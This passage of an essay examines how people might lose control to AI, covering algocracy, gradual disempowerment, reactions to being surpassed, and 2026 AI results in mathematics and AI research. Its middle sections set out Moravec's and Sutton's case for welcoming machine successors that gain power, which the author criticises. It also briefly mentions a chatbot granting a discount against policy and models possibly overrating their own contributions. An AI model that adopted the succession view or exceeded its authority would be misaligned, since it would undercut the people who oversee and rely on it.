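Citizens might also lose their say because they could no longer understand how the state reaches its decisions. In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) adapted an older argument about rule by experts. If some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it can seem to follow that those people should rule. David Estlund called such a system "epistocracy". In Danaher's version, algorithms replace the experts, and the case for using them grows stronger as they get better at public decisions, even if citizens cannot follow their reasoning or take part.

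Danaher thought this threatened the legitimacy of government even if the decisions were good and nobody's privacy suffered. He considered two responses. Citizens could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose whatever the algorithms do better. Or they could accommodate the algorithms and try to keep up, for instance by having people review the results or by enhancing human abilities. But reviewers might not understand what they were reviewing. He doubted that either response would work without endangering other things people value.

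Most citizens cannot follow how a central bank sets interest rates, and few think this makes the bank illegitimate. But a parliamentary committee can question the bank's governor, who can give reasons and lose the job if they are bad. Algorithms would be less accountable than experts if nobody could give the reasons for their decisions.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the danger of giving control away, but also that citizens can still hold someone responsible. The tax authority used an algorithm to select applications for fraud checks, and officials wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of families, who often could not find out why. Harsh laws and stubborn officials also did much of the damage. After years of harm, journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

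Governments have since begun to use AI much closer to the centre of power. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reported that text written by a language model had appeared in an act of the British Parliament. He interviewed dozens of officials, advisers and politicians, mostly anonymously, and heard about a quiet transfer of control over the advice and intelligence behind government decisions. Parliament still voted on the act, and members can reject a passage whoever drafted it. A few lines of AI-written law are far from making that vote a formality like the monarch's assent. That would happen only if members routinely passed whatever the system wrote because they had no other source of advice.

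A person who formally has the final say over an automated system may have little power to prevent its failures and still be blamed for them. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person can absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Dunn is more worried about the foreign companies that own the models than about the models themselves. The historian Jill Lepore takes a similar view in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview introduced by Hedges (2026), when she discusses a small Silicon Valley elite that wants to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. If they are right, it is misleading to say that people give control away, because others are taking it from them.

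### What people can no longer do

People delegate all the time without losing control, so this view needs a way to tell when delegation becomes a loss of control. Chin and colleagues propose judging by what people can no longer do rather than by what AI systems can do. They take control to include being able to set goals, achieve them, and revise them later.

Suppose a town council lets an AI system plan its bus routes. The council remains in control if it can decide to put service to poor districts ahead of speed, check whether the buses reach those districts, and get the routes changed. But if it has dismissed its planners, it may want different routes and have nobody who can draw them up or judge the ones the system produces. In that case, the council has lost control of its buses, even though the AI system neither sought control nor gained it.

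Lacking an ability matters much less when somebody else has it and can be persuaded or paid to use it. Chin and colleagues write that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest, but he can still eat if he can hire a cook. AI could make delegation harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that they think AI will soon do, so a town that wanted human planners again might find that no young people had learned the job.

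Chin and colleagues also count trivial losses of control, such as when an Air Canada chatbot offered a customer a discount against company policy. We would learn little from a long list of such incidents about whether humanity is about to lose control over the future, because that depends on how important the lost abilities are and how hard they would be to regain.

### Whether people could refuse

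The most natural objection is that people have handed decisions to doctors, civil servants and markets for centuries, mostly with good results. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these arrangements still relied on people. Civil servants have to live under the laws they administer, and markets depend on what customers spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all kinds of thinking. The full argument therefore needs AI that can replace people in almost every job, but that AI only has to be cheaper or slightly better than people, not superintelligent. If people remained necessary for some important work, they would keep some bargaining power.

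Another objection is that competition does not force everyone to delegate. Suppose a firm spends 100 dollars on each order when people check its AI system's work, and 90 dollars when they don't. If the mistakes they would have caught cost 15 dollars an order in refunds and fines, the unchecked system costs 105 dollars, and firms that keep their checks have lower costs. But if a better AI system cuts the cost of mistakes to 3 dollars, the unchecked system costs 93 dollars, and those firms have to drop their checks or lose business. Competition therefore pushes harder towards delegation as AI becomes more reliable, which could increase the danger that people give away control.

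Governments can require every firm to keep people in charge, so that no firm loses out to domestic rivals by doing so. Foreign competitors may still gain an advantage, but countries often accept such costs. France has had a 35-hour standard working week for over two decades and remains rich. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules requiring human control to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. A country might accept being 5 per cent poorer than its rivals for the sake of self-government, but find it much harder to do so if its rivals were ten times as productive or had far stronger armies.

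The people who own AI companies could also refuse to give control away. In November 2026 Axios reported on a debate over whether people should eventually hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and said that some people inside Anthropic were open to the idea. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Six days later, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) warned that machines could soon make key decisions across society.

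Amodei clearly rejects a deliberate decision to let machines govern. Castro distinguishes such a decision from letting machines do more of the work, analysis and deciding that people do now. A society could firmly refuse to let machines govern and still reach much the same result by handing over these tasks.

Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. The essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* predicts that AI systems will make up 99 per cent of the workforce within twenty years, including soldiers and police, and uses the dispute to ask whom they would obey. Anthropic declined to take part in something it thought wrong, as soldiers have sometimes done. Such refusals are a real check on government, but this one depends on the company's managers,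 whom citizens did not elect and who may give in or lose the contract to a less scrupulous rival.

Ownership may not protect people for long either. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though it started with most of the wealth. But the House of Lords kept its veto over most legislation until 1911, so the example also suggests that people who start with wealth and legal power can keep some of it for generations.

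Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They may even react to what they expect, as customers do when they ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any machine takes over much.

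This is a good reason to doubt that people would quietly become powerless, but Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether institutions might correct one another, and concluded that their connections can spread the damage too. Success would depend partly on when people began to resist, because strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the people taking part. Butler's Erewhonians got rid of their machines, but only after a civil war that killed half the population.

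## Shame, awe and pride at making something greater than oneself

Some people would mind being surpassed by machines even if nobody lost a job, a vote or any say over the future. Others would be glad, and a few already are. Their reactions depend largely on what they think gives people their worth, and on whether they see a more capable machine as a sign of their own failings, as something to worship, or as something like their child.

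### Ashamed of having been born

In March 1942 Günther Anders, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany and was living in California, went with a friend he calls T. to an exhibition of new technology. He wrote in his diary that when one of the more complicated machines began to run, T. lowered his eyes, stopped talking and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy old tools among such precise machines. Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who stole fire from the Greek gods and gave it to people. He made it the subject of the first essay in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956).

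People are usually ashamed in front of somebody, but Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* points out that Promethean shame needs no onlooker, human or divine. It is also more than envy of a machine's speed or accuracy. Engineers had designed every part of the machines at the exhibition for a purpose, while T. was born with hands that nobody had designed, and practice could make them more skilful without changing where they came from. He could not help having been born, but people are often ashamed of things they cannot help, such as a stammer or a poor family.

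The idea goes back to Anders's philosophy before his exile. He held that human beings discover they did not create themselves, and Historical Materialism describes the resulting feeling as a "shame of origin". A machine did not make itself either, so by that standard it has just as much to be ashamed of, but somebody meant it to be the way it is. Its owner can also repair it or exchange it for an identical one, and Political Theology explains that the ashamed person longs to be repairable and replaceable too.

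Desperado Philosophy quotes a passage in which Anders says that anyone who reacted to a working computer with pride, because people had built it, would be a clown. Hardly any of the visitors to an exhibition of such machines had helped to build them, and for the rest the machines were evidence of what they could not do.

Anders's evidence is thin, because he inferred a change in the human soul partly from one friend's posture. He also exaggerated on purpose, comparing his method to a microscope, which has to enlarge things before anyone can see them. But a biologist can check one microscope against another, and Anders offers no similar way to check his claims. Most people feel no shame in front of a crane or a pocket calculator. Shame seems more likely when a machine surpasses someone at what they are proudest of.

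Present-day AI only partly fits his description. An AI model gets its abilities from training, which nobody worked out in detail, much as T. got his hands by being born. It still has the other advantage, though, because a company can copy, store and restore it unchanged.

Anders feared that people who felt inferior to machines would let machines decide for them. His example was the Korean War, when, as he told it, the American government took strategic decisions away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain". Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, stresses Anders's complaint that the operators could feed the machine only what they could express as numbers, so that the destruction of a country became a matter of profit and loss. The story is doubtful as history. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951 after the general publicly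 opposed his policy of keeping the war limited, which explains the decision without a computer.

Anders also argued that people can now produce far more than they can take in. He called this the "Promethean gap", and it does not depend on anyone feeling ashamed. It includes gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body. He wrote that people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot adequately picture its consequences, and that they can bomb hundreds of thousands of others but cannot mourn them. Similarly, someone can understand Hubinger's estimate of the danger from AI and feel little about it.

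Anders thought that people might be unable to meet the demands of their products, since they can redesign their tools much more freely than themselves. He did not conclude that people should speed up to keep pace.

Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism does. Anders thought nobody was immune to the gap, whatever their status, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for it. Political Theology illustrates the shame with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a worker cannot keep up with the assembly line and ends up inside the machinery. But the company's president keeps ordering the line to run faster, and a worker who understood this might feel angry with the president instead of ashamed that he cannot keep up.

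### Whether spirit sets people apart

The German writer Rüdiger Safranski also starts from injured pride, but he thinks people can recover from it. His book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("the fourth affront") takes its title from a 1917 essay in which Sigmund Freud argued that science had injured humanity's self-love three times. As Mint summarises them, Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people and apes share ancestors, and Freud found that the conscious self "is not master in its own house". Safranski counts AI as the fourth injury because he thinks machines will outdo people in many kinds of intellectual work, if not all. The Mint columnist finds this especially humiliating because people made the machines.

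Freud's claim that Copernicus wounded human pride by moving the Earth from the centre of the universe is not entirely reliable as history. Dennis Danielson, a historian of ideas, has pointed out that in medieval cosmology the centre was the lowest point of the universe, farthest from heaven, so moving the Earth away from it could look like a promotion. Whether a discovery humiliates people therefore depends on what they had been proud of.

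Safranski makes a similar point about AI, arguing that people are special because of their *Geist*, or spirit, and were wrong to credit their intelligence. In Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, he says that living intelligence sits in a body and always comes with moods and memories. He calls mathematics and chess dead spirit and is happy to leave them to machines. He thinks the hurt comes from discovering how mechanical parts of our own thinking are, including our habit of producing stock phrases.

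In *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, Watson lists many things AI lacks, including feelings, a body, an unconscious, a will, morality and creative imagination. He worries that people will treat machines as persons while becoming more like machines themselves. He recalls E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), whose hero goes mad after falling in love with a woman who turns out to be an automaton.

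The Mint column objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, although scientists are only beginning to understand consciousness. Safranski reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT says it cannot suffer, marvel or die. This is weak evidence, because a company could train the same model to claim the opposite.

His list also mixes abilities with inner experience. Creative imagination is at least partly an ability, and people can test for it by looking at what a system produces. If spirit includes abilities like this, machines may come to surpass people in spirit too. If it includes only inner experience, no amount of skill will let a machine overtake us, but then the answer offers little comfort to a mathematician who was proud of what she could prove rather than of having moods.

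Inner experience does not set people apart from animals either. A dog has a body, moods and fears. People have usually distinguished themselves from dogs by their intelligence, which Safranski tells them to stop relying on. He could answer that only people have both intelligence and an inner life, or that only people reflect on their own lives, but his argument would be stronger if he stopped looking for something unique to people. A person's suffering matters even though dogs suffer too, and it would still matter if machines could suffer. Vallor's argument that people are worth more than the problems they can solve is similar, because it does not require that this be true only of people.

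### Serving one's own handiwork

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence approved by Pope Francis. It warns against looking to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which people could share their lives and responsibilities. The note calls it idolatry to substitute a man-made thing for God, and it suggests that AI may tempt people more than older idols did because it speaks, or seems to, while the idols mocked in Psalm 115 have mouths but do not speak. The note concludes that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping themselves, and humanity would become "enslaved to its own work".

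The psalm also says that those who make idols will become like them. Anders, a secular critic, observed much the same thing when he described people longing to be things.

Believers have a particular reason to object, because they think worship belongs to God alone. Others can accept part of the argument. People spend their lives serving things that people made, such as cathedrals, nations and constitutions, and many of them are better for it. The danger is forgetting that people made these things and may change them. Engineers who call a future superintelligence godlike, as Watson says some in Silicon Valley like to do, encourage people to forget this. Safranski wants to meet any claim by AI to total power with the separation of powers, which people invented to restrain kings.

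Admiring a machine is far from worshipping it, and most people who ask a chatbot for advice do neither. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has emphasised other dangers. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in his encyclical *Rerum novarum* (1891), and the new pope saw AI as raising new questions about human dignity, justice and labour.

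### Machines as descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as children of our minds and saw nothing shameful or idolatrous in being surpassed by them. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but the machines would eventually leave to seek their own fortunes, and humanity, like an aged parent, would "silently fade away". He thought this need not be much of a loss, because the machines could carry on everything important about us.

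Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), takes a similar view. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient when people could rejoice in their greatness. He set out his reasons for expecting succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, so people will not agree on how the world should be run.
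2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton also told Patel that people produce children without understanding how they work, whereas they can understand and deliberately improve the minds they design. He regards this change from replication to design as one of the great stages in the history of the universe. The contrast between being born and being made, which made T. ashamed, is therefore a reason for pride in Sutton's view.

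Sutton's fourth step is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about ability and power. But even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, which is no reason to welcome it. Death is also inevitable, and people still try to delay it. Sutton accepts that people have some choice about how to regard their successors, either as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

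A serious objection to both men is that our machine descendants need not care for us. Children usually care for their parents because they grew up depending on them and because people have evolved to form such attachments. Machines would have neither reason to care unless someone gave them a substitute, as Hinton hopes to do. Moravec's image of an ageing parent also makes the process sound gentler than it might be. Parents die of old age whether or not their children do well, and their grandchildren live on. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, and if machines took its place, human children would lose their future too.

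The successors would also have to be worthy of the inheritance. A superintelligence that cared only about counting grains of sand would be a poor heir. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an even bleaker possibility, a future full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, which he likens to a Disneyland without children. Succession would bring that future if Safranski is right that AI is dead spirit. Conscious machines might deserve to flourish alongside us, but that would not give them a right to replace us.

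### Why parents and teachers are glad

Leonardo da Vinci wrote in a notebook that a pupil who does not surpass his master is a poor one. According to the biographer Giorgio Vasari, Leonardo's own master, Andrea del Verrocchio, gave up painting when he saw the angel that the young Leonardo had painted in Verrocchio's *Baptism of Christ*, indignant that a boy knew more than he did. Historians doubt the story, but people have repeated it for centuries because they find it believable.

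Parents and teachers may be glad to be surpassed for several reasons. They love the child, or at least wish her well, so they welcome her success for its own sake, and they helped to bring it about. A teacher usually also cares about the subject, and a pupil who surpasses him will take it further than he could. None of these reasons requires the child or pupil to be grateful, but they are much weaker when teacher and pupil are competing for the same commission, as Verrocchio and Leonardo might have been.

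The first reason is hard to apply to a product that a company owns. If an AI system has no inner life, there is nobody to wish well, and its maker's pride is more like an engineer's pride in a bridge. If the system does have interests, its maker still looks less like a parent, because a company can sell the system's labour and delete it once a better one is built, and parents may not treat their children that way.

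The second reason gives AI researchers some cause for pride, but it is less clear what it gives anyone else. *Antiqua et nova* points out that people wrote the material AI trains on, so millions of people contributed to these systems, most without agreeing to it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of books. An author in that lawsuit could reasonably feel that she had helped to make something very profitable that belongs to somebody else.

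A person who loves a subject can be glad of progress whoever makes it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had called proving the Riemann Hypothesis his dream since his student days. In November 2026 he announced a proof, which other mathematicians are still examining. He wrote that he had guided the company's model, Claude, through the work until "Claude began to leave me in awe", as Giella reports. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* quotes his recollection that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the end. He also wrote that he and Claude had had a great time together.

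Alpöge was unusually well placed to enjoy being surpassed, because he had chosen the problem, steered the model and received much of the credit. He also works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called the timing "horrible" and denied that it was cynical. His enthusiasm for AI seems to predate his job. He left academia after seeing GPT-4 in 2023, and later called it the most interesting thing humanity had ever created. Yet he dismissed Claude's 250,000-page attempt to write out the proof as unreadable "slop".

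The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2003 that people feel awe when they meet something vast that does not fit their understanding of the world. Alpöge's account matches this closely. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He had produced something he could not take in, as Anders would have predicted, and he found it wonderful. Some of his colleagues feel differently. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes reactions to an earlier run of AI results, and mentions "mad" and "sad" mathematicians as well as hopeful ones.

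### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go players have lived with machines better than them for longer than mathematicians have. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one in Seoul. Lee apologised for his play, and after the third defeat he said the loss was his, not humanity's.

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player through frantic effort, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he again linked his retirement to AI, telling the *New York Times* that after losing to it he could no longer enjoy the game.

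A leading Go player could once believe that he was finding the best moves anyone could find. After 2016 Lee could still beat nearly every human opponent, but he could no longer believe that. The speed of cars doesn't make sprinters retire, because nobody ever thought that sprinting was the fastest way to travel.

Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost to AlphaGo five games to nil in October 2015 and then helped DeepMind test it. When AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol in Seoul that it calculated a human had a one in ten thousand chance of playing, Fan called the move beautiful. He also improved by playing against the program. *Wired* reported during the match that his world ranking had risen from 633rd into the 300s.

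Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues found a similar improvement across the profession in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better they judged the player's decision to be. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns, about ten thousand for each move.

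By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Professionals also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in their games. These new moves became more common and more strongly associated with good decisions.

Shin and colleagues could not compare these players with professionals in a world without AI, so some other change in training may have contributed. But the timing fits AI as the cause, and players had no comparable improvement in the decades before. The researchers also used an AI program to judge play, so players who copied such programs would score well. This is a minor problem because the program does play better than any human. The measure of novelty is more doubtful. A move that nobody had recorded before 2016 counted as new the first time it appeared, even if the player had learned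 it from an AI program. Professionals could therefore be moving away from past play while playing more like one another.

Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves by professional players from around the time an AI Go program became publicly available. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes afterwards, especially early in the game, when outcomes are hardest to calculate. Younger players improved more than older ones. They had spent less of their lives learning the old ways of playing, and most had never had Lee's claim to be the best Go player, human or machine.

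## How far AI systems have passed the people who build them

People could accept that machines play Go better than they do and still doubt that AI systems could surpass them at nearly all intellectual work (claim 2). Until recently, these sceptics could point to research mathematics as work that machines could not do. Lucas and Penrose had used mathematics to argue that minds outdo machines. In 2026, mathematics became the field with the clearest evidence against the sceptics.

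### Problems with known answers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, commissioned mathematicians to write a collection of problems called FrontierMath. A problem in the hardest level, Tier 4, can keep a specialist busy for weeks. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, so a program can check whether a submitted answer is correct.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a new Tier 4 of 43 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the new set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that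 its scores can no longer be used to distinguish better models. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, since a right answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty. But if Tier 4 had about the same error rate as the rest of FrontierMath, the corrections would explain less than half of the rise.

No single mathematician knows all the specialities that FrontierMath's problems cover, so the model did surpass people on this test. But someone already knew the answer to each problem, and the model only had to give the answer, not prove it. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so outsiders cannot rule out that this gave its model an advantage.

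### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

An open problem has no known solution for a model to copy. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used difficult mathematics produced by people, but that no human deserved credit for the solution.

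The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), announced on 8 September, OpenAI presented a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in a finite time. A swarm of 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, according to The Week's *Proof*. OpenAI published the paper with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

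A month later Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that the two versions do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. So the problem is probably solved, but the computer check does not verify the paper that people have been trying to read.

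Credit for the result is also disputed. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on the problem for months with help from an OpenAI model. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's system might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies. If he was right, the system contributed less than the announcement implied. On 20 November he and Alpöge announced their own result, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

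OpenAI's 6 October release is better evidence of breadth. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, without a mathematician steering it.

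Even if every manuscript dealt with a different problem, the model produced something publishable on only

722 / 4,000 ≈ 18 per cent

of what it tried. That is a low rate for an exam, but these were open problems from across mathematics and theoretical computer science, and no human mathematician could come close to it.

Some manuscripts have been checked better than others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that specialists have worked through the proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, while nobody has unpacked some other recent AI proofs. Many other manuscripts come with Lean code. Neal McBurnett, who is not a specialist, downloaded all of it and confirmed that the proofs were internally consistent, but he writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he did not understand any of them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes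 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without Lean code could contain errors.

On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, but outsiders cannot check any of the 1,147-page proof. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. The associated prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", roughly a minimum mass for its particles, so proving existence alone would not solve it. On the same day OpenAI published its model's work on two other famous questions, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the limits of fast algorithms. Experts have only begun to study these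 two results.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. He conjectured that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, and mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many there are below a given number.

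Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reports on the proof's status conflicted over the next few days. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified it. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), dated 22 November, repeated this and quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who gave the proof a 98 to 99 per cent chance of being correct. He cautioned that the code had to prove the hypothesis itself, not a similar statement.

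On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. When Alexandr Wang responded to the result a day later with a warning about superintelligence, it had already passed these checks.

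Their certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he checked this proof as well, on computers at the University of Waterloo, and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

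People have checked the proof much more thoroughly than they understand it. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page working draft from 22 November, derives the Riemann Hypothesis from thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work of preparing them, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. The article also reports that the organisation Axiom Math has extended the method to further functions. That claim is unconfirmed because Axiom Math's code relies on three outside theorems that still need to be compared with the published versions.

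On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents it as the first accessible account of the proof's central logic. In the same month, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof. Both may be right, because a six-page note can explain why an argument works while leaving out most of its details. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, and its president says the rules predate AI.

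Claude's attempt to write out the proof reportedly filled 250,000 pages, but that may not be a real count, since Alpöge later apologised for a joke about the figure.

### What Claude contributed

According to Quanta Magazine, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the system. Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports this. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas, one of them new, that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he found the right place in number theory to try them. Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him, including a suggestion about how long one chain of constructions should be.

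Alpöge had not mastered some of this mathematics, so Claude surpassed a professional number theorist at parts of number theory. But it's unclear whether Claude would have found the proof without him, since nobody has published such an attempt. A person might also have found a proof alone. Alessandro Maria Masullo has spent nearly twelve years on his own proof without using AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers the draft of more than 900 pages credible, though Masullo says it is far from ready.

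Unlike in the 1960s, the cautious forecasts were wrong this time. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

These successes do not settle whether AI systems are better mathematicians than people, because mathematicians want more than proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. Claude's help in shortening the Riemann proof is a step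 toward AI systems that also explain proofs better than people do.

### Research on AI itself

Most people who build AI systems are not number theorists, so a more direct comparison is how well the systems do their builders' own work. This comparison also matters more for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines to be better than people at designing machines. The evidence here is weaker, because most of it comes from the companies that build the systems.

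In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". By its count, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Those models might overrate their own contribution, but if they did so by about the same amount each month, the rise would still be real and only the level would be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. That figure measures only the quantity of code, and a researcher who wrote a tenth of it may still have made all the important decisions.

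OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This too is the company's own measurement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system can save its makers a great deal of time without being better than they are at research. OpenAI hopes to have a system that can work as an independent researcher by March 2028.

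Kirgis and colleagues describe an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

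Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the split between engineering and results fits the record in mathematics. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, as Claude could run its proof through Lean, but no program can determine whether an experiment answers an interesting question. The study is also compatible with Anthropic's index. Claude might lead a quarter of the company's work if that quarter is mostly tasks with clear measures of success, inside projects that people designed.

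### One model, two scores

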